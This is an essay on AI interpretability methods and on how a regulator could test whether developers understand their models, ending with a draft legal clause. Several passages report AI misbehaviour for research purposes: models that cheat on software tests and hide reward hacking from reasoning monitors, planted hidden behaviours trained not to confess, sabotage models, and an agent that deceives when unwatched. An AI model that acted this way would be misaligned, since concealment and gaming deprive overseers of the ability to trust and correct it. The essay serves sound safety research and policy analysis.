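A label can score well on this test even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random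 noise in place of the usual word vectors, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to label correctly, even if the network does nothing useful with the word. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract concepts would. So the autoencoders do seem to pick up something that training created, but the usual scores don't measure it. A developer who reports that 90% of its labels are accurate has not shown that it understands what the model learned.

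In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The hard part was recognising it in prompts disguised by tricks that were absent from the training examples. The team compared a detector built from a few readable features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's raw numbers, fitted to examples labelled harmful or harmless. They had expected the feature-based detector to be less easily misled by coincidences in the examples, but it did worse. A summary of their work, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, reports that the linear probes were nearly perfect and that features which looked interpretable often stayed inactive when they should have been active. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* likewise found that adding autoencoders to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

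These results count against using autoencoders to detect things people have already named. The best remaining argument for autoencoders is that they might reveal a goal nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because it needs labelled examples. If nobody had suspected that the maze agent cared about colour, nobody would have built a probe for red, but an autoencoder might still have turned up a feature for it. Because autoencoder features miss some cases, though, a developer who finds no active feature for deception can't conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

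The Google DeepMind team has since stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models and now prefers work it can test on concrete safety problems, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He draws on Anthropic's research into evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. If testers can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, they can see whether its behaviour changes without reading the rest of the model.

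### Circuit tracing

Even a complete list of labelled features wouldn't explain how the model uses them. Anthropic published two papers on this problem in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for following a computation from one feature to the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

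A layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position. Circuit tracing begins by replacing the MLPs with something more readable, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding the state it reads. If aᵏ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and Wᵏ→ˡ contains the directions in which those features contribute to layer l, the predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

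ŷˡ = W¹→ˡa¹ + W²→ˡa² + … + Wˡ→ˡaˡ.

Training again minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

On a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the version with the transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

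To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output as "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, but the error nodes have no interpretation.

The researchers can then draw a graph of the computation. Each feature's contribution to another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and the contributions add up. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "capital" feature has strength 3 and a connection of weight 1 to the same feature. They contribute 2 and 3. If an error node contributes another 1, the total is 6, and the researchers can account for five-sixths of it.

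A graph for even a short prompt may contain millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential ones. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the most important inputs, and a version cut to 55 nodes accounted for 70%.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder may reach the same output by a different route. The researchers test it by changing features inside the original model. When they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

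Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, features for possible last words, including "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. Changing those features at that point changed how likely the line was to end in "rabbit". The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

The researchers report that the method gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a share of prompts, not of the model, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they judged satisfying. They say that even the successful examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

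The method can also fail to explain the most important part of a computation. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B. The graph traced this choice to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark the correct answer. In another test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the reason for the refusal. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because a wrong goal is most likely to affect behavior on unfamiliar inputs, where a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly.

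Still, circuit tracing could in principle distinguish the door-seeker from the red-seeker in a single training maze, where they behave the same way, because redness would contribute 0.3 of the door-seeker's score and 0.7 of the red-seeker's.

This approach would work less well on a model that pursued a different goal only after recognising that training was over. The features for that goal might be inactive during every test, and the graphs show only active features unless researchers already suspect that a particular inactive one matters. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem with false answers. When Haiku recognises a name, some of its features suppress its "can't answer" features, so explaining why it invented an answer may require knowing why those features were inactive.

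More people can now look for such failures because Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that applies the method to models with public parameters.

### Models trained to be readable

Developers can also try to make a model readable from the start. Rudin does this for decisions based on tables of data, but her models, which fit on an index card, can't write text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried it with small language models at OpenAI by forcing most of the learned parameters to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

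After each training step, the training algorithm keeps the largest parameters in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer as training goes on, until only about 1 parameter in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

The researchers trained their models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

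One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Removing everything outside the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, while removing just the circuit severely damaged it.

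A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far. In a made-up example, a simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, which falls below the threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long enough nested list would cause the model to make an error, and it did. The same kind of list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

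This result is encouraging for alignment because understanding the mechanism let the researchers predict a failure in new conditions, but it is a very small success. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable.

The larger obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. At those ratios, if an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that training readable frontier models this way is infeasible. They also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no reduction in computation would make them readable.

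Developers have started to use sparse models to interpret ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with simple maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

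*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in sparse models can be explained one by one. This wasn't true of the ordinary models used for comparison. Weitzel's doubt that a language model's parameters have individual meanings therefore seems right for ordinary models, but whether it holds for a given model depends on how developers train it.

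### Why written reasoning is not enough

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text without any special method, but the models may still be opaque.

But the text is another output of the learned parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations for each token it writes. If it chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each token it writes can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of information. The text does affect the answer, because the model reads each token back in before it produces the next. But the text can leave out other things that affected the answer, as when Haiku reached "Austin" by way of Texas without writing "Texas".

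Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how much models leave out of their written reasoning. The researchers put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases in which the model changed its answer to match. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only a quarter of these cases on average. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of them.

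A model's written reasoning is still valuable evidence. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that cheated by ending software tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. A written plan to cheat gives developers good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model behaved properly, because it may have cheated without writing about it.

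Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not used for any of its released models, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

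If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model wrote about hacking would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. So the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the original run.

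Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the text informative. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. This ability makes the absence of suspicious remarks less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything.

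Developers may also build models that write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth can pass its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. It can therefore do more of its reasoning in activations, which developers can read only with methods like those above.

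### What developers still can't read

| What developers want to know | Where they have had some success | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|
| What internal states stand for | Many features of ordinary models, including commercial ones | Features that the methods miss or label too coarsely |
| Why a model gave a particular output | About a quarter of the prompts that researchers tried on Haiku, and only in part | Steps that depend on attention, and many unusual prompts |
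| The whole mechanism behind a behaviour | A few simple tasks in small weight-sparse models | Complex behaviour, and frontier models generally |
| What a single parameter does | Many nonzero parameters in weight-sparse models | Most parameters in ordinary models |
| What a model will do in unfamiliar conditions | Particular failures, such as the one with long lists | What a frontier model would pursue |

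The spam filter's developers could probably make it readable with modest effort by retraining it so that each of its 50 hidden units kept connections to only 10 words. That would reduce its parameters from 50,101 to 601, and the words connected to a unit would suggest what that unit responds to. The developers would have to check whether the smaller filter still caught enough spam.

The agent's developers have nothing comparable. They could label many of its features, trace some of its actions and read the reasoning it writes, and any of these might expose a wrong goal. But each method could also miss such a goal, so finding nothing wouldn't rule one out. Interpretability has reduced representational opacity most for individual features and simple behaviours, and least for the goals of the most capable models, which alignment researchers most need to understand.

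## Could a regulator test whether developers understand a model?

A regulator could test some kinds of understanding today, but no existing test could show that a developer understands a frontier model well enough to rule out a wrong goal. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Evan Hubinger (2023) proposed that evaluators examine how well developers understand what model their training produced and why, as well as how the model behaves. He would make the requirement stricter as models become more capable, but he admitted that it was "very unclear" how anyone could prove such understanding. The main candidate tests are predicting what a model will do, finding a fault planted in it, changing its behaviour in a planned way, and proving a limit on its errors.

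### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A good explanation of a model should help people predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) measures an explanation's usefulness as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

If assessors correctly predict 70% of a model's outputs without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation's usefulness is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first score matters because people can guess many outputs without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

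*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models and found its causes by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, misdescribed a function in a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The tools often detected both the edited concept and the behaviour. However, when the researchers checked one tool's outputs for causal statements, they found that the outputs identified the concept as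 the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it was.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a model with about 2 billion parameters to follow hidden rules, such as answering yes only if oversight is low and logging is off. Because the researchers had trained in the rules, they knew the right explanation for each copy's decisions. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

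Prediction has worked better on very small models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 of them to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, or accept it only if the brackets are also properly nested. The first rule accepts the string ")(" and the second rejects it. The researchers could predict which rule a model would follow on strings like this one from how it distributed its attention on familiar strings.

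But the attention patterns did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues disabled one common pattern, the models followed the nesting rule more closely. A regulator might accept a correct prediction anyway, since a barometer helps forecast storms without causing them. However, the researchers learned the connection from 270 similar models, and a company may have only one frontier model of a given kind.

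Hubinger has two objections to prediction tests. A developer could pass by training a similar model and watching what it does, which requires no understanding. Success on cases that people can test also may not carry over to the one they worry about most, when a model has a real opportunity to escape control. A regulator can deal with the first objection by taking the developer's explanation before choosing the test inputs, then giving it to assessors who can't run any model. The second is harder to deal with because a test can easily miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one situation in 10,000, a test with 200 randomly chosen situations has only a 2% chance of including one where it misbehaves.

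### Finding a planted fault

Another way to test developers is to hide a known fault in a model and see whether they can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

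Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained these versions not to confess. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It had up to ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

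With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any parameters or activations, by using a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue. A developer could therefore pass a planted-fault test without understanding how the parameters produce the fault. To test that kind of understanding, the regulator would have to ask for the mechanism as well as the fault.

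The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later tested the agent on models steered towards honesty. The agent found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs on two of the groups, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. However, the best prompting tool had already reached 83% and 87% on the same two kinds of model.

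A regulator would also have to check that the fault exists. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria fixed in advance, and only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour. The paper's own search method worked on all seven.

These success rates help to show how much a clean search is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds such goals 58% of the time and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

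(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%.

With the 22.2% success rate of the hardest group, it would still be 8%.

Real goals may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planting a fault through narrow training leaves traces that might be missing when a fault arises more diffusely. Hubinger adds that these exercises test tools across many models, not a developer's understanding of one model. Planting the fault in a copy of the developer's own model would partly meet that objection. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test of Anthropic's own auditing process, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. But nobody had trained those three models to hide their sabotage.

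### Changing a behaviour as planned

Developers who understand a model should be able to fix it, so a regulator could ask them to remove a fault without damaging anything else. One suggestion in the comments on Hubinger's post is to let developers remove the fault only by deleting training data, because they would then have to know what the model had learned from which examples. But this would mean retraining the model each time, which would be far too expensive for a frontier model.

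Changing the activations takes fewer resources, but success doesn't show that the developers found the right mechanism. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two ways of pushing a model to a chosen next step in a calculation. Editing the part of the activations where the researchers had located the relevant information worked 80% of the time. Steering worked on 64% of new examples, although it mostly changed the activations outside that part. Someone who saw only the outputs could have thought that both methods acted on the same mechanism.

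A regulator should ask developers to state beforehand what a change to a model will do and what it will leave alone. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used a similar practice when editing models to correct failures, recording which checks each edited model should pass or fail before evaluating it so that the theory couldn't be adjusted to fit the results.

### Proving a limit on errors

The most rigorous test would be to require a proof of the model's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks, similar in design to language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has 8,320 learned parameters. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could establish a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them.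 Accuracy averaged 99.92%. This method took about 140 trillion operations per network and didn't require any understanding of how the network works.

The researchers then worked out how the networks did the task. A network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. They used facts like these to avoid checking most inputs.

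| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation leaves out small, irregular parts of the network. A proof has to cover the worst possible combination of these parts, even if their effects usually cancel out. The problem could become much worse in deep networks. If each of 80 layers could enlarge an error by 10%, the worst case would be 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000 times the original error.

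Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations of how small networks learn to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. Two earlier teams had disagreed about this, and neither team's explanation led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. With their new explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it took to run every input.

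In their method, the program that calculates the guarantee never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation supplied to it is false. This would be very valuable to a regulator, who wouldn't have to judge whether the explanation sounded convincing. A developer who exaggerated would get a weaker guarantee or none.

The main limitation is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the model should do. Such a statement is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for pursuing the goal that developers intended. Later work has extended guarantees to larger networks by proving narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that simplified circuits agree with image-recognition models across a range of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far sparse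 autoencoders and transcoders can depart from the layers they are meant to explain in language models of up to about 2 billion parameters, but it does not prove limits on what the models will do.

### How far the tests are from frontier models

| Test | Experiment | Parameters in the largest model | A trillion-parameter model is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of edits | Karvonen and colleagues | 27 billion | 37 times |
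| Predicting hidden rules | Zhong and colleagues | About 2 billion | 500 times |
| Finding planted faults | Sheshadri and colleagues | 70 billion | 14 times |
| Proving accuracy | Gross and colleagues | 8,320 | 120 million times |

The tests that come closest to frontier scale provide the least information about how the parameters work. Running every input through an ordinary language model is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ possible prompts of just four tokens.

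### Who has to prove what

To show that a company did not understand its model, a regulator would have to prove a negative about the company's engineers, using evidence that the company holds. A rebuttable presumption would solve this problem by treating every system with learned parameters as not understood until its developer proved otherwise. This approach would resemble the American rule on clinical software.

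A presumption of opacity is fair only if developers have a realistic way to rebut it. The maker of a credit scorecard can rebut it, but nobody can yet do so for a frontier model. For frontier models, the presumption would therefore work like a rule that covers every model with learned parameters, at least for now.

The legislature would also have to set a pass mark. Suppose it requires assessors to predict at least 90% of 200 test cases correctly. A developer whose explanation supports only 88% accuracy on average would have about a 22% chance of passing by luck. If it could try five times with new cases, it would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once. The regulator would need longer tests, a limit on attempts or both.

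A regulator also learns little about the worst case from a pass mark based on the average. Hubinger therefore argues that tests of understanding should concern worst-case behaviour. He also considers a more modest standard, which would require developers to explain every failure after it happened. Developers might be able to meet this standard sooner, but it would help only with failures that people survive and notice.

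### Who counts as the developer

Many companies build on models that somebody else trained. Sheshadri and colleagues' models show how little further training it can take to change one. They could implant a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 6,000 conversations. If each had 1,000 tokens, this took roughly

6 × 70 billion × 6 million = 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations,

about a four-millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A law that ignored small modifications could therefore treat a model as understood after someone had given it a new goal.

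The alternative is to treat anyone who changes the parameters as the developer of the new version. This makes sense when a large company retrains a model to run its customer accounts. It is harsh on a dentist who downloads a public model and fine-tunes it to write appointment reminders. The dentist can't explain 70 billion parameters, and the company that trained them may not know the dentist's version exists. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't control or count the versions people make.

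One solution is to let people who modify a model rely on the original developer's explanation if they show that it still works for the new version. Most public models would have no adequate explanation, so the dentist would still be covered. The legislature could keep the dentist's duties very light by basing them on what the system can do.

People can also change what a system does without changing its parameters. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because parts of the app outside the model had led it to produce the material. An opacity trigger based only on parameters would not treat the app's makers as developers.

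### Checking evidence that only the company has

Regulators need much less access to check a prediction than to check an explanation. The developer could submit its explanation along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameters, a short code that would change if any parameter changed. The regulator would then choose the inputs, ask independent assessors to predict what the model would do, and watch it run. Inspectors could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer was still using the tested model.

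Explanations need closer inspection because they can be persuasive but wrong. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing words with synonyms could greatly change which features appeared most active. In one example, rephrasing a request about growing a pathogen switched its features to ones about workplace culture. The models also react to rewording, so the explanations don't account for all of the change. But an inspector who saw only one version of the prompt could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

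Inspectors would therefore need to run the company's interpretability tools on inputs they choose themselves, perhaps on the company's premises to protect the weights from theft. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A regulator could use these as conditions for accepting evidence. An explanation would not count if only the company's staff could use the tools needed to reproduce it.

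### What developers would gain by looking, or by not looking

An exit from oversight would give companies a financial reason to understand their models. Suppose oversight costs a company $20 million, and an $8 million research programme has a 50% chance of producing an explanation good enough to escape it. The programme's expected gain is

0.5 × 20 − 8 = $2 million.

The same exit also gives companies a reason to exaggerate. If the company could spend $1 million on an overstated explanation with a 30% chance of fooling the regulator, its expected gain would be 0.3 × 20 − 1 = $5 million. A $5 million fine whenever the regulator caught the exaggeration would reduce this to $1.5 million, making the honest programme the better investment. The fine should apply only to deliberate exaggeration, because otherwise companies would be afraid to submit honest work that might fail.

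Companies could also train models to do well on the test. A model that behaved predictably on the kinds of input inspectors use might be no easier to understand on other inputs. The regulator would have to keep changing its inputs, and developers would still learn something about the test from each round.

The wording of the duty affects whether companies look inside their models. If the law applied only when a company knew of behaviour it couldn't explain, it would cover a company that investigated and found 300 puzzling features, but not one that never looked. A presumption of opacity removes this incentive not to investigate, because a company that doesn't look stays covered.

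A covered company still has a reason not to look for signs of a wrong goal, because finding them may lead to delays, extra tests or a ban on release. The legislature could require certain investigations of every capable model and punish companies more severely for hiding a fault than for the fault itself. It could also promise not to fine companies for problems they report promptly, though it would still need the power to stop a dangerous release.

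### A model clause

A clause based on these ideas might read:

*This Act applies to every system with learned parameters unless its developer proves that independent assessors, given a written explanation of how those parameters produce the system's behaviour and one hour per case without a computer, can predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs that they could not predict without the explanation. Anyone who changes a system's learned parameters becomes the developer of the changed system and must prove this again.*

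The time limit prevents a developer from handing over the full list of parameters as its "explanation" and leaving the calculation to a computer. The test uses inputs for which assessors couldn't otherwise predict the system's output, so a system can't escape oversight just because its ordinary behaviour is easy to guess. The regulator would set the pass mark and choose the inputs.

| System | Covered? | Reason |
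|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule | No | It has no learned parameters |
| Credit scorecard | No, once its developer submits the formula | An assessor can work out a borrower's score in about 30 steps |
| Chess program | No | It has no learned parameters |
| Spam filter | Yes | Nobody has labelled its hidden units, and the full calculation takes 28 hours by hand |
| Agent | Yes | Nobody can write an adequate explanation |

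The clause sorts the five systems the same way a test of representational opacity would, but it relies partly on their size. If the spam filter's developers cut it to 601 parameters, an assessor could work through the calculation in about 20 minutes. The filter would escape oversight even if nobody knew what its hidden units responded to. A legislature could probably accept that mistake, because a network small enough to calculate by hand in an hour is unlikely to pursue a hidden goal.

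The agent raises a more serious problem. Giving it access to a bank account would let it do far more harm but would change no parameters, so the company that gave it access would not become its developer. The Act would still cover the agent, but the duties would fall on whoever last trained the model, who might not know about the bank account. The legislature would need a separate rule for companies that connect a model to new tools.

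## How would the law's scope change as interpretability improves?

The scope of an opacity trigger could change without new legislation. If developers learned to explain a system, the regulator might lose authority over it, depending on which kind of opacity the law specified.

### Three ways the scope could move

A law triggered by essential opacity might never release a system from oversight. If the test is based on the number of operations a system performs, the result stays the same whatever developers learn. Under the stricter test, which requires that a system be impossible to explain, a system that somebody managed to explain would never have qualified for oversight in the first place.

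A trigger based on present representational opacity would currently cover both the spam filter and the agent, but it would release systems as developers worked out what their internal states stand for. Its scope could also expand, because developers may switch to designs that are harder to read. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, already treats such changes as relevant. One example it gives of what developers should report is a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

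A trigger based on learned parameters covers the credit scorecard, the filter and the agent. It would still cover them after their developers had explained every parameter, because explaining a system doesn't change how it was made.

Progress in interpretability can therefore remove only the filter and the agent, of the five test systems, from the law's scope, and only if the trigger is based on present representational opacity.

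### If developers can explain only some behaviours

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full understanding of how agents carry out long tasks as far beyond current capabilities. But it says researchers could soon explain particular mechanisms that matter for safety, such as the circuits involved in following harmful instructions or suppressing oversight.

If the agent's developers manage this, a law that required a complete explanation would still cover the agent. A law that required developers to explain only 90% of a system's behaviour might not, even though the unexplained 10% could include what the agent does when nobody is watching. That law might also stop covering the filter once its developers had labelled 45 of its 50 hidden units, but the filter's risk was already low.

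The agent's risk would fall somewhat, because its developers could monitor the circuits they understood. But finding one circuit that suppresses oversight doesn't rule out others. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of credibly showing that a model has no dangerous mechanisms "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. Partial explanations might justify changing some of the agent's duties, but not releasing it from the law.

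### If developers fully understand a capable model

If developers could explain everything the agent does, both the filter and the agent would leave the trigger's scope. Suppose, as before, that the agent has a 10% chance of being misaligned and could do $100 million of damage. If a full explanation cut the chance of nobody noticing from 50% to 1%, the expected harm from misalignment would fall from $5 million to

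0.1 × 0.01 × $100 million = $100,000.

This assumes that developers act on what they find. A developer could pass the test in the model clause by accurately explaining that the agent will deceive its users whenever it expects to get away with it. Assessors would correctly predict the deception from the explanation, and the law would stop applying. The legislature could also require the developer to show that the agent has no dangerous goal, but that would test safety rather than opacity.

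The risk of misuse would also remain. If there were a 2% chance that a criminal would use the agent to do the same $100 million of damage, misuse would add $2 million to the expected harm, 20 times the expected harm remaining from misalignment.

Better understanding might reduce that figure. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, traces misuse partly to opacity in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He points out that developers can discover a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, he thinks they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. But an opacity trigger wouldn't require a developer to do either before releasing the model.

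### If only another AI can explain the model

AI systems already help interpret models by labelling their features. Such a system might eventually explain the whole agent, but in terms too long or unfamiliar for any person to follow. The model clause would still cover the agent, because the clause's assessors have one hour per case and no computer. The clause would probably stop covering the filter, since the same AI could help people write a short explanation of such a small network.

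If the law treated explanations from a developer's AI tools as the developer's own understanding, the agent would also leave the law's scope. Its risk would have fallen only if the explanation was accurate and someone had used it to look for faults. The regulator would also be relying on a second model that people might not be able to interpret.

A proof would reduce the need to trust that second model. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One program that checks proofs in a widely used formal language is only 300 lines long. An AI could therefore write a proof that nobody could follow, and people would have to trust only the short checking program, which Tegmark and Omohundro would not let an AI write.

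### Proof in place of understanding

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI developers to prove that a potentially harmful system meets safety standards before anyone deploys it, much as drug companies have to satisfy the FDA. A neural network would learn to do a task. Another AI with full access to the network would then extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. People, with help from AI, would specify what the code must and must not do, and AI would look for a proof that the code complied. Powerful computers would run only code that had such a proof.

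They don't expect the translated code to perform worse. They think the advantage of neural networks is that training can improve them through many small adjustments, which is much easier than searching through all possible programs. Once training has found a good method, ordinary code should be able to carry it out just as efficiently.

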